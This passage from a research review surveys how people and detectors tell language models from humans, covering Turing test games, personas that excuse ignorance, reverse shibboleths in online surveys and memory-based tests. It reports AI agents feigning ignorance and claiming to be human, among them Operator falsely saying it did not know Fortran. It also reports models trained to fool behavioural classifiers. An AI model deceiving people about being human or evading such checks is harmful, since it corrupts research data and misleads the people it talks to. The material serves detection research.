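The finding about ignorance has some weaknesses. Few interrogators gave this reason, and those who did had already made up their minds. They could give it only if they had asked a question that a witness failed to answer, and people who think of asking such questions may be better interrogators in other ways. Jones and Bergen raise the same doubt about the most accurate strategies, which were to type something bizarre or to try to override the witness's instructions. Ignorance also points to the human only as long as the machine keeps answering. Once models feign ignorance well, interrogators who take it as a sign of a human will start picking the machine.

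In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran 36 three-party games in Finnish with judges in Finland and GPT-5.2 as the machine. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Written and spoken Finnish differ widely, and judges often took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author. They gave this reason in 23 exchanges and were right twice and wrong 15 times, because the colloquial answer usually came from the model. Segersven and Henttonen attribute this to outdated beliefs about what AI can do. In earlier games of this type, where people tried to pass as members of a group they did not belong to, language was the cue that worked best.

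The Finnish judges did better when they considered what language models are known to be good or bad at. In the 24 exchanges where they relied mainly on this, right verdicts exceeded wrong ones by 29 percentage points, which is just short of statistical significance. 36 games are too few to show that the judges had no skill, since judges who are right 60% of the time could easily give 17 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones.

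The Finnish test also updates a claim about what models can work out alone. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a press release about the 2026 paper, Bergen doubts that models are as good at figuring out what would make them seem human as they are at doing it. GPT-4.5 did indeed need somebody else's persona. But Segersven and Henttonen only described their experiment to GPT-5.2 and had it write a persona prompt, and the persona it came up with included not knowing everything. (They also told the model to match the length of the human's answer each time, which must have helped.)

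In the same release, Bergen attributes the models' wins to humanlike mistakes rather than displays of knowledge. That is plausible, but the persona also changed the models' style, and nobody counted how many games were decided by a mistake.

### A persona that excuses ignorance

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London, where a chatbot named Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges that it was human after five-minute conversations. Its developers had presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine who was writing in a foreign language. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, citing Turing's prediction that by about 2000 machines would fool interrogators 30% of the time. Turing had not offered that figure as a pass mark, and many researchers rejected the claim.

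Goostman was an older type of program, with prepared replies and little knowledge of anything. It could not answer most questions, but its claimed age and nationality gave judges an innocent explanation. Never having heard of the Beatles and writing odd English would have seemed suspicious in an adult from London, but plausible in a boy from Odessa.

Jones and Bergen's 19-year-old persona solves the opposite problem. GPT-4.5 could answer most questions, and the persona gave it a reason not to. The judge sees much the same thing in both cases, a young person who shrugs off a question. A judge who only reads the reply can't tell whether the program has no answer or is withholding one.

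The interrogators in San Diego did not know the persona in advance either. They learned of it from the witness, who might mention in the second message that he was a student and spent his time gaming. An interrogator who hears this early will expect him to know less about the Thirty Years' War and will find "no clue lol" natural. The witness therefore partly sets the standard for his own answers. Human witnesses gain less from this because they mostly just describe themselves. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

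But a young persona is expected to know other things. Someone who claims to study in San Diego ought to know the current slang and where people eat lunch on campus. The undergraduate interrogators, who shared that world with their human witnesses, were more accurate than the Prolific players against every machine in the table. Jones and Bergen think this common ground may explain the difference, but they also found that the undergraduates did better with all but one of the strategies, including some unrelated to campus life. Even so, the undergraduates picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

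### Judges who cannot ask questions

People often come across a bot without talking to it, for instance by reading its exchange with someone else in a comment thread. Rathi and colleagues imitated this with a *displaced* Turing test, in which 109 students each read 50 of 500 transcripts from earlier two-party games and decided whether the witness was human. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original interrogators in the same conversations.

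The readers did particularly badly with the best GPT-4 witness, which they judged to be human 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the real people. They recognised ELIZA, a much simpler program, in 85% of cases. Some of the gap between readers and interrogators may reflect who took part, since the interrogators came from social media and the readers were undergraduates. But readers are also at a disadvantage in judging a witness's knowledge because they can't ask questions. If a witness mentions that he restores tractors, an interrogator can ask how he would free a seized piston, while a reader sees an answer only if the interrogator asked.

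Readers did worse with longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suspect this is because interrogators could end the conversation as soon as they felt sure, so short conversations are more likely to contain something revealing.

They also ran an *inverted* test, in which language models were the judges. GPT-4 was right only 36.4% of the time and classed about two thirds of the real people as machines. Newer models are much better at this. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave a range of judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, with one human witness in each pair. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the human 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76% of the time, compared with 55% for the interrogators who had held the conversations.

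The persona made both the models and the people much less accurate:

| Judge | Accuracy, no persona | Accuracy, persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |

A judge that could identify the plain models almost every time had little evidence left once they adopted a persona. Any misplaced knowledge that remained in those conversations was too rare or too slight to help a capable model much. GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses statistical patterns in wording, scored 89% overall, and the persona barely affected its score. It scored only 59% on ELIZA, because ELIZA's canned sentences don't resemble a language model's output. The witnesses with personas therefore still left traces, but these were in the probability of their word sequences, which human readers can't perceive.

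Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the witnesses they judged, and Hager and colleagues warn that the two models may have been trained on similar text. AI judges have done worse in other tests. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with spoken dialogues, human judges were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45%.

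### Passing for one particular person

A model playing a generic persona can leave most of that persona's life blank, but one that impersonates a real individual has to cope with people who know him and what he knows. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the *Personal Imitation Game*, in which an interrogator chats with two players, a friend and an impersonator of that friend, and has to decide which is which.

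The researchers first had people play the game in groups of three who knew one another well. Interrogators found their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing. The researchers then built an impersonator of the lead author from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a now-obsolete Google model. It could search 434,085 messages from his private conversations and also had a short autobiography and a personality profile. The interrogators this time were friends and colleagues who had known him for two to 13 years. The researchers did not tell them that a machine might be playing.

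Interrogators chose the system over a human friend who was also pretending to be the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the author himself in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so it remains unclear whether the system is more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author. When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected that a player might be an AI.

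One rule of the game limits what these numbers can show about knowledge. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize for asking personal questions unrelated to it. Wellyanto and colleagues wanted to avoid questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have ended the game at once but are the first questions a suspicious friend would ask in real life.

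Knowledge came up anyway, as when the system mentioned the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum. Its persona had no evident reason to mention the temple. The interrogator had to look it up, and wasn't sure that his friend had ever been to New York. Another interrogator recognised the real author because he brought up New Orleans, where they had held a bachelor party. The system saw that exchange too but did not take it up, though the man it was imitating could hardly have forgotten the party. Both examples come from interviews after the game, though, and most groups in the all-human games had relied on word choice, typing habits and a couple of personality traits. When interrogators spotted the system, it was often because it overdid the author's style, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times.

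### Whether judges get better with experience

People seem likely to get better at telling language models from humans as they get used to the models. If every developer stopped changing its models today and researchers repeated the same Turing test each year, then on this argument the win rates would fall steadily as the public learned the models' habits. A win rate of 73% would then partly measure how new the technology was to the judges. Cicero's *On Academic Scepticism* contains a much older version of this idea, that people who keep hens can tell apart eggs that look identical to most of us.

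In Jones and Bergen's data so far, interrogators who often used chatbots were no more accurate than the rest, and neither were those who said they knew more about how language models work. This held for the undergraduates, the Prolific players and the 15-minute games. It matters for any law that depends on what an ordinary person would notice, because regular chatbot users don't seem to notice more than other people.

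But comparing people at one moment doesn't show how they change over years, and using chatbots might not help people recognize them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day always knows that it is a chatbot, so they get no practice in telling it from a person. They learn how an assistant behaves by default, and a persona changes that behavior. Of the people who signed up for the Finnish test, 83% used language models, yet the judges still treated slang as a human trait.

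Something close to the frozen-model experiment has already happened by accident. LLaMa-3.1-405B played the same persona against Prolific players in both the five-minute and the later 15-minute games, and its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Both declines fit the argument, but they are small enough to be chance, and the later interrogators had three times as long. ELIZA's results also suggest that such learning spreads slowly, if at all. The program is about sixty years old and still won 23% of its five-minute games, presumably because hardly any of the interrogators had ever talked to it.

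Practice on unlabelled examples looks more promising. The students who read transcripts for Rathi and colleagues improved slightly over 50 of them without being told the answers, and many reported that they had stopped looking for formal grammar and begun to distrust excessive slang. People can do better still when they are given the answers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers judged written passages, and those told immediately whether they were right became more accurate. Those who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Prior use of AI made almost no difference, as in San Diego. Exposure alone didn't help either in *AI or Human?* (2025), where participants judged whether a person or a language model was operating a robot and stayed at chance throughout.

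Written passages are easier to practise on than live conversation, because they can't adapt to the reader. The closest thing to a live test with repeated practice is *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), in which middle-school students played a group game and tried to vote out an AI player. The odds of a correct identification rose by about a fifth with each round, and on the second day the students needed fewer rounds. They also increasingly used information that the AI player did not have.

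Classmates share plenty of information that a model could not have read about. Two strangers online share very little, so they can rarely catch a persona by what it fails to know. They can still ask about something the persona should not know.

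## Questions that machines can answer and most people cannot

For about twenty years, website owners who wanted to keep bots out gave visitors a task that a machine would fail, called a *CAPTCHA*, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the classic version, visitors type out some warped letters, and in later ones they click on every photograph with a traffic light in it. A question about something the persona should not know works the other way round, because the person asking it expects a human to fail.

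### Tasks that machines used to fail

Survey researchers borrowed the idea of the CAPTCHA. In a research poster, Rodriguez (2022) presented screening questions designed to be easy for people and hard for bots. One showed a picture of feet and asked what would happen to them on a warm, sunny day. People recognised that the feet would melt, while bots gave answers such as "SNOW".

In *Bot or Human?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) looked for a single question that would separate a person from a chatbot. They tried tasks that people should pass, such as counting the occurrences of a letter in a string or the islands on a small map, and two tasks that people should fail. One of these tested memory, with questions such as the capitals of all the US states or the weight in grams of the world's heaviest lemon. The other was to multiply two four-digit numbers. Ten people answered ten questions of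 each type, and for most types they had 10 seconds per question, too little to search the web or find a calculator.

| Task | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Spelling under a substitution rule | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Random edits to a string | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Counting islands | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Recognising pictures made of typed characters | 100% | 6% | 0% |
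| Memorisation | 6% | 99% | not tested |
| Computation | 2% | 99% | not tested |

The 2% figure for computation understates people's ability. Wang and colleagues accepted any product within 10% of the right one, so rounding was enough. For 4,812 × 7,390, multiplying 5,000 by 7,000 gives 35 million, and the exact answer is about 35.6 million. Plenty of people could do this in ten seconds, but participants often said they didn't know, so the task partly measured their willingness to try.

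Most of the tasks meant to stop machines became ineffective almost immediately. GPT-4 failed them unaided, but when the researchers told it to write a program for the problem, it got everything right in four of the table's five rows of tasks meant to be hard for machines. Current agents write and run such programs without being told to. Pictures made of typed characters remained difficult for longer, and even GPT-4o, which can process images, solved only the simplest of those puzzles.

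CAPTCHAs with photographs have also weakened. Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025), in *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, had OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, fill in a survey 100 times in March and April 2025. It could usually tick the box marked "I am not a robot", but it sometimes spent so long on the photographs that it got no further. A later version of the test, Google's reCAPTCHA, sets no task and scores the whole visit from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person). It failed to detect Operator. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each in early 2026, and the score detected two agents every time and never detected three others.

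Garbled text is the clearest example of a reversal, because it was first used to expose AI systems and later to keep people out. Science in the News' *Unmasking AI with a Single Question* describes a 2023 experiment with simple questions, such as whether water is wet or dry, in which every real word had a nonsense word attached. People always answered correctly and the AI systems, including ChatGPT, never did. Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot* describes a later sign-up test for AI agents at the company Browser Use, a maths problem about two trains and a bird, written in random capitals and full of stray punctuation. The company had retired the test by August 2026. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a general test of this kind for services that want to admit only AI agents, with a time limit meant to be too short for a person.

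### Shibboleths and reverse shibboleths

In survey research, a *shibboleth* is a question that the intended respondents can answer and others cannot. The term comes from the Book of Judges, in which the men of Gilead identify fleeing Ephraimites by their inability to pronounce the "sh" in "shibboleth" and kill them. Martherus and colleagues give the example of a survey of physicians that asks for a diagnosis. This excludes most people who are not doctors, but it does little to exclude language models, which can often make the diagnosis too.

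A *reverse shibboleth* is a question that researchers expect nearly every human to fail and a language model to answer. The survey that Operator filled in 100 times had three of these questions. Operator answered two of them correctly every time. The third was to write a Fortran program that prints "hello world", and Operator wrote a correct one 97 times. In the other three runs, it falsely replied that it was not familiar with Fortran.

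Nobody had told Operator to pretend to be human, although it claimed to be human every time it answered that question in the survey. Its 97 correct programs are therefore poor evidence of what an agent does when the person running it wants it to pass as human. The study also had no human respondents, so it could not measure how many people would answer such questions correctly. Martherus and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a few would. A Fortran programmer would, and so would anyone who copied the few lines of code from a web page.

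WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to include difficult maths problems that only a bot can solve quickly, and to screen out respondents who answer both quickly and correctly. Speed matters because a person with a calculator could also solve the problems, given a minute.

### When the machine declines

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested a *synthetic respondent*, an AI agent that fills in a survey as if it were a person. He gave it six reverse shibboleths 300 times, with a new persona each time, and it declined 97.7% of the tasks. It never wrote any Fortran. It attempted the calculus task most often, but still declined it 88.3% of the time. Most of the few attempts across all six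 tasks came from personas with postgraduate degrees.

This is *feigned ignorance*, because the model could have done much of what it declined to do. Westwood had used questions of this kind while developing the agent, so the figure shows what an operator who expects reverse shibboleths can achieve. An agent that meets an unfamiliar type of question may do worse.

A refusal is now weaker evidence of who is answering than a correct answer is. Suppose that 97% of people would decline the Fortran question (a guess, since neither study asked any people). Operator declined it 3% of the time, so a refusal would be about 32 times as likely from a person as from Operator. The agent in the later study declined it every time, so a refusal would be slightly more likely from that agent than from a person. A working program still exposes a bot if whoever runs it took no precautions. But as more people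 who run bots take precautions, the question will catch fewer machines and still flag the same human Fortran programmers.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, dispute how much the study shows. They object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else can check the central results. They also point out that he never tested the agent in a managed panel, where the company that recruits respondents follows each member's account from survey to survey and checks their devices. An agent that passes one survey might not last in such a panel. Of the five, Andrew Gordon works for Prolific, which runs a managed panel, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. *PNAS*, which had published the original study, rejected the reply in May 2026, and Rothschild and his colleagues released it as submitted.

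The code for the tool that fakes survey respondents is understandably unpublished, so the exact figure of 97.7% rests on one researcher's report. The objection about panels is a good argument against the title's talk of an "existential threat", because an agent has to get into a survey before it can distort it. The objection does much less to weaken a refusal as evidence of a machine, since an agent that declines to write Fortran in an isolated survey would presumably decline in a panel as well.

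Newer results from Prolific support the narrower point. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared several ways of detecting agents, including two reverse shibboleths to which a person should reply "I don't know". The respondents were 125 people with very good records on the platform, and five agents that each took the survey 25 times. Four of the agents were commercial products, and Prolific built the fifth to evade detection.

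| Respondent | Gave the expected "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| People | 68.8% |
| Claude | 73.9% |
| Perplexity | 78.3% |
| Prolific's own agent | 87.5% |

Three of the agents therefore seemed more ignorant than the people. Overall, the two questions caught 47% of the agents and wrongly flagged 31% of the people, the worst result of any method in the comparison. Prolific sells the product that did best, so it had an interest in the other methods doing badly. For the overall rate to reach 47%, the other two agents, from OpenAI and Google, must have admitted ignorance only about one time in eight, so reverse shibboleths still worked against those two in early 2026.

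Gordon attributes the refusals to the way developers train models to express uncertainty. That may be right for some of the commercial agents, in which case they were not pretending. But the agent that declined most often was the one designed to avoid detection, and its refusals look more like feigned ignorance.

The 31% of people who failed may have guessed the answer, looked it up or known it. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people answered only 6% of the memory questions correctly, but they had ten seconds for each, and the questions were different. The two figures are therefore compatible, and they show that how ignorant people appear depends heavily on the question and the conditions under which they answer it.

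### Being ignorant of the right things

An AI system can easily refuse to answer one question, but matching the gaps in one particular person's knowledge across dozens of questions is harder.

Westwood also asked his personas for the capitals of all 50 US states. They got 74.8% right overall, which he calls "unrealistically high" and a possible giveaway. The score rose with education, from 30.0% for personas who had not finished high school to 95.5% for those with a postgraduate degree. Personas were also more accurate about their own state's capital, which they got right 90.7% of the time. Both patterns are realistic, because education and familiarity affect what people know, and a machine that failed at random would show neither.

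The scores may be unrealistic at both ends. The postgraduate personas averaged 95.5%, or about 48 capitals out of 50. Wang and colleagues treated anyone who got more than 95% of such a list as a machine, so the average postgraduate persona would have been just over their threshold, although the people in their study had to produce the list in seconds. At the low end, adults who left school early may know more than 15 capitals, and the agent may have been caricaturing them. About one persona in eleven did not know the capital of its own state, which could be too many. We can't tell from the study alone, because it gives no results from real people on the same questions.

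Human norms, meaning figures for how many people of a given kind know each thing, would help because two respondents with the same score can differ greatly in plausibility. Suppose that 95% of people like the persona know fact A, 60% know fact B and 5% know fact C. One respondent knows only A and another knows only C. If knowing one fact has no bearing on knowing the others, the probabilities of these two patterns among real people are

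$$P(\text{only A}) = 0.95 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 = 0.361,$$

$$P(\text{only C}) = 0.05 \times 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.001.$$

Both respondents answered one of the three questions correctly, but the second respondent's pattern of answers is 361 times rarer. Over thirty questions, such differences could multiply enough to be quite decisive.

That calculation wrongly assumes that knowing one fact is independent of knowing another. Someone who can name the capital of Vermont is more likely than average to know New Hampshire's, and a bus driver who remembers every result of one football club knows many facts that few other people do. A test that treated each fact separately would flag him as a machine. Norms would therefore have to record which answers people tend to know together, as well as how many people know each one, and that takes far more data.

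A group of personas can also be too ignorant. One of the reverse shibboleths was to quote the first paragraph of the US Constitution, and all 300 personas declined. But that paragraph is the preamble, which many Americans learn at school and anybody filling in an online survey can paste. In a real sample of 300, somebody would surely have done it, if only to show off. Any one of those refusals is believable, and it is the 300 in a row that are not. (The crowd of personas who all knew the melting point of aluminium had the reverse problem.)

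The same is true of questions that need no special knowledge. In the survey, Operator gave its ZIP code as 90210 (Beverly Hills), 10001 (Manhattan) or 90001 (Los Angeles) more than 80% of the time.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that even trivial questions can help distinguish a language model's answers from a person's. They asked survey participants for the shape of a red ball. Of the 46 participants they suspected of using a language model, 80.4% called it a sphere or spherical, while 68.6% of the others called it round or a circle. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 named a scientist (six chose Alan Turing), compared with only one of the other participants. The others more often chose someone they knew, such as a dead relative.

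Much as with English spelling, the better answer, "sphere", differs from the ordinary one, "round". But Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used a model and inferred it mostly from copying and pasting, along with what participants admitted. Nearly all the suspected participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and nearly all the others from Prolific, so part of the difference between the groups may come from differences between the two platforms' users.

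Current agents seem to differ most from people in their written answers. Rilla and colleagues gave the same survey to their nine agents and 3,242 people. It asked for five things that came to mind on hearing "artificial intelligence", and for a short explanation of how much the respondent knew about AI. Every agent was far from the human average in the content of these answers. The agents were much closer to it in their ratings and in how long they took. These distances are between averages over 40 runs, so a researcher can't tell from them how often one agent would stand out in one survey.

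*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) comes closer to judging individuals. Its detector compares several written answers from the same respondent with a small set of answers from verified humans. It beat the best existing detector by 0.14 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It performs worse with fewer written answers and cannot work with only one. The detector looks for regularities in how models write and behave rather than testing knowledge, but a test of ignorance would also need many answers per respondent and a sample of people to compare them with.

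Such a sample is harder to find than it used to be because researchers mostly recruit online, where some respondents may be machines. Researchers disagree about how many are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Gordon, covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform, and the flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and has not let outside researchers examine its detector.

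*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, also from 2026, used different tests on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed them, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. Norms gathered on the platforms with the highest failure rates might partly reflect machines' answers. Testing people under supervision avoids that, but it also prevents them from looking up the preamble to the Constitution, as they could at home.

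## Tests of human limits in memory and thinking

A model can avoid revealing itself on a question about Fortran by declining to answer, but to fail a memory test as a person would, it has to make a long series of the kind of mistakes a person would make. This is the main reason some researchers have moved from testing facts to testing for human limits. Oh and Linzen (2026) describe two ways in which language models outdo human readers. Models retain a large number of facts from training, which reverse shibboleths probe, and they can recall a particular word from many pages earlier in their input almost perfectly.

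Limits also vary much less from person to person than knowledge does. Plenty of people know Fortran, but hardly anyone can repeat 50 digits after reading them once, one at a time. A tester therefore doesn't need to know who the speaker claims to be, since a warehouse worker and a professor should both fail the digit test.

### Remembering a list in order

In a *serial recall* task, an experimenter shows a list of items, such as digits or words, one at a time, and the participant repeats them in the same order. People's mistakes follow a regular pattern. They do best on the first few items (*primacy*) and better on the last ones than on the middle (*recency*). They also correctly recall a smaller share of the items as the list gets longer (the *list-length effect*). An *error profile* records how often someone gets each position right at each list length, and what kinds of mistakes they make,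 such as swapping two neighbouring items.

Suppose two participants each recall six items out of ten. One recalls the first four and the last two, while the other recalls the second, third, fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth. Only the first participant's mistakes look like ordinary forgetting.

A language model has no comparable reason to forget, because the whole list is still in its input when it answers. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* that a person sees each item disappear, and that the memory of it then decays and suffers interference from other items. The six open models they tested repeated lists of 50 digits with 99% to 100% accuracy, whereas people typically manage about seven digits. The models were much worse at reversing a list. With 15 digits, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 83% of the time and Qwen2-7B never did.

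*Are they human?* (Schug and Lake, 2026) proposes serial recall as a test for detecting machines in online studies, because machines can do it too well to pass as human. The simplest way to use such a task is to exclude everyone who scores above a cut-off just below perfect recall. However, anyone who wrote the items down would also exceed the cut-off, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate a machine or an exceptional memory.

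A model can stay below such a cut-off by giving some wrong answers, which is almost as easy as declining a question. Schug and Lake therefore also tested models they had told to imitate the limits of human *working memory*, the small store that holds information for immediate use. They analysed the answers with cognitive modelling, which describes mathematically how people do a task, and could still tell these models from the online participants.

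### Telling a model to forget

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, May 2026) compared nine models with 50 people on ten memory tasks. The researchers wanted simulated students for teaching programs to practise on, not a way to detect bots. A program that practises on a student with perfect memory will learn to teach badly, so the simulated students need to forget what real students forget.

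They scored each model on how closely its results matched the whole spread of human results:

$$\text{humanlikeness} = 1 - \int \left|F_{\text{people}}(t) - F_{\text{model}}(t)\right| dt,$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of scores at or below $t$, with scores rescaled by the range possible on the task. The measure equals 1 if the two spreads are identical. It takes no account of which mistakes produced a score.

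Without instructions to act human, the models were close to perfect on all ten tasks. Every model could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. Telling the models to simulate a participant in a psychology experiment did not change how humanlike they were on this task. A reminder that people have limited memory made a few models more humanlike, but on a task about who lives in which city, both instructions made GPT-5.4 less humanlike. Instructions helped consistently only when the task was to retell a short story.

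Showing GPT-5.4 the complete results of five real participants also helped, but only if the results came from the same task. Results from a word recognition task did not help it with digits, or vice versa, although both tasks test working memory. The model had apparently learned what mistakes look like in one task, but not a general human limit.

Restricting the information available to the model worked better. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues had each model store what it had read in at most four notes and then answer from the notes alone. Four is roughly the number of chunks psychologists think working memory can hold. The limit raised humanlikeness on the digit task by as much as 0.61. It was less reliable for factual passages, where it made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6, presumably because a capable model can summarise a whole passage in four notes.

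The mistakes themselves were still unlike people's. When people recalled a list of digits wrongly, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time. For models reminded of human memory limits, the figure was 87%, because they often reproduced the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle. With the four notes, models often gave the beginning of the list and then stopped. The difference also appears in how often one mistake follows another:

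| Who recalled the digits | Chance of a mistake straight after a mistake |
|---|---|
| Models reminded of memory limits | 56.1% |
| People | 71.2% |
| Models with four notes | 94.1% |

The two methods miss the human figure in opposite directions, so some mixture of them might match it. But the mixture would also have to match humans in the length of its answers, the position of its mistakes, and anything else a tester measured.

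Some features of human memory are poor evidence that a subject is human because models share them. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found that models broadly reproduce several classic human memory effects, though they are more accurate than people and suffer less from interference. A tester therefore needs more evidence than a primacy effect. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports an effect that seems to be reversed in models. In people, new learning usually disrupts memory of older material more than the older material disrupts memory of the new. In every model tested, the older material caused more disruption.

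False memories may be another difference. Someone who studies a list such as "bed, rest, awake, dream" will often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. According to *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), participants in a well-known 1995 experiment claimed to have seen such missing words about as often as the real ones. GPT-4 did so 11% of the time, and an agent that kept its memories as text never did. However, this experiment is in psychology textbooks, and a model that recognises it could claim to remember "sleep". The effect is easier to fake than an error profile because it needs only one specific mistake per list.

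### A model trained on psychology experiments

A developer can train a model on what people did instead of describing human limits to it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, this way. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants, and trained the model to predict each choice. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

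They measured the predictions by the negative log-likelihood, which for one choice is

$$-\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model had given to what the person actually chose. Lower is better. For participants left out of the training, the average was 0.44 for Centaur and 0.58 for the original Llama. Since $e^{-0.44} \approx 0.64$ and $e^{-0.58} \approx 0.56$, Centaur typically gave the real choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur also predicted people better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

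Predicting a person's next choice is easier than impersonating someone, however, because the predicting model sees everything the person has done so far, while an impostor has no human record to continue. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) deleted the instructions from four tasks and left only the record of play. Centaur still predicted the choices better than the specialised models. It did so even when they replaced the instructions with an order to always press J, which should have made its predictions useless. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the record, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

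Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through some experiments from start to finish, feeding its own choices back in. In a game of choosing between two options with uncertain rewards, it scored an average of 54.12, close to the human average of 52.78, and explored the options much as people did.

O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article for *Science*, reports tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues in which Centaur could recall up to 256 digits. A University of Edinburgh lecture on the dispute adds that Centaur either retained a list completely or lost it completely, which people don't do. Bowers and his colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model lacks the most basic constraints of human thinking and so behaves implausibly when an experimenter changes the task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with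 LAPITHS* (2026) likewise points out that Centaur's design includes no decay and no capacity limit like the human one. Centaur learned how people respond to lists of the lengths in its training data, and nothing forced it to respond as people do to longer ones.

### How a person does the task

Much of what is characteristic of people appears in how they do a task, before they reach a score. For *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded how participants arrived at their scores. Their test set, CogCAPTCHA30, combines a CAPTCHA with 29 tasks from psychology, each designed to take less than a minute. They compared 97 people with 150 runs by agents, 50 each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The people and agents used the same web pages.

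On the CAPTCHAs, people and agents were about equally good at picking the right pictures, but they clicked them in different orders. In a gambling game with four decks, the researchers recorded how often a player stayed with a deck after winning and left it after losing. For lists of digits, they recorded swapped digits and how recall differed between the beginning, middle and end of the list.

The agents' scores were indistinguishable from people's on 13 of the 30 tasks. The researchers then trained a classifier for each task and measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 matched tasks, classifiers given only the scores averaged 0.55, while those given data on how the participants had done the task averaged 0.88.

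That result concerns agents that nobody had trained to behave like people. In a second experiment, Rmus and colleagues took three tasks that they could present as text and counted how often a classifier accepted a model's session as human. The commercial models passed at most 20% of the time and Centaur passed 44% of the time. They then trained models of five sizes, some to copy people's individual choices and others also to match the measures that the classifier used. The averages were:

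| What the classifier examined | Trained on choices | Trained on the measures too |
|---|---|---|
| The measures used in training | 42% | 66% |
| Other measures of the same task | 34% | 39% |
| A different task | 17% | 20% |

The largest model trained on the measures passed 90.5% of the time when the classifier used those same measures. A published list of measures is therefore a poor defence against anyone willing to train a model on it, and a tester would have to keep changing the tasks or hide some of the measures.

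Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, a summary by three of the researchers, describes the test as robust when the AI system doesn't know how it will be evaluated. All three work for Roundtable, which sells a way to verify that users are human. "Robust" is too strong for the middle row of the table, where about four in ten sessions passed on measures that the models had never trained on. But the classifier had been given no examples from the specially trained models, and might have been better at catching them if it had. The drop on a different task is stronger evidence for the company's case, although it comes from only three tasks and one small group of people.

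### Systems built for one test

Huskey, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test*, built an agent to take a single test of attention that depends on fast responses. After seven revisions of its code, the agent's three attention scores were within published human norms and 95.8% of its responses were correct. But its response times still differed from those of 796 people. They formed two clusters, because the agent sometimes failed to detect what was on the screen, and successive times were too similar.

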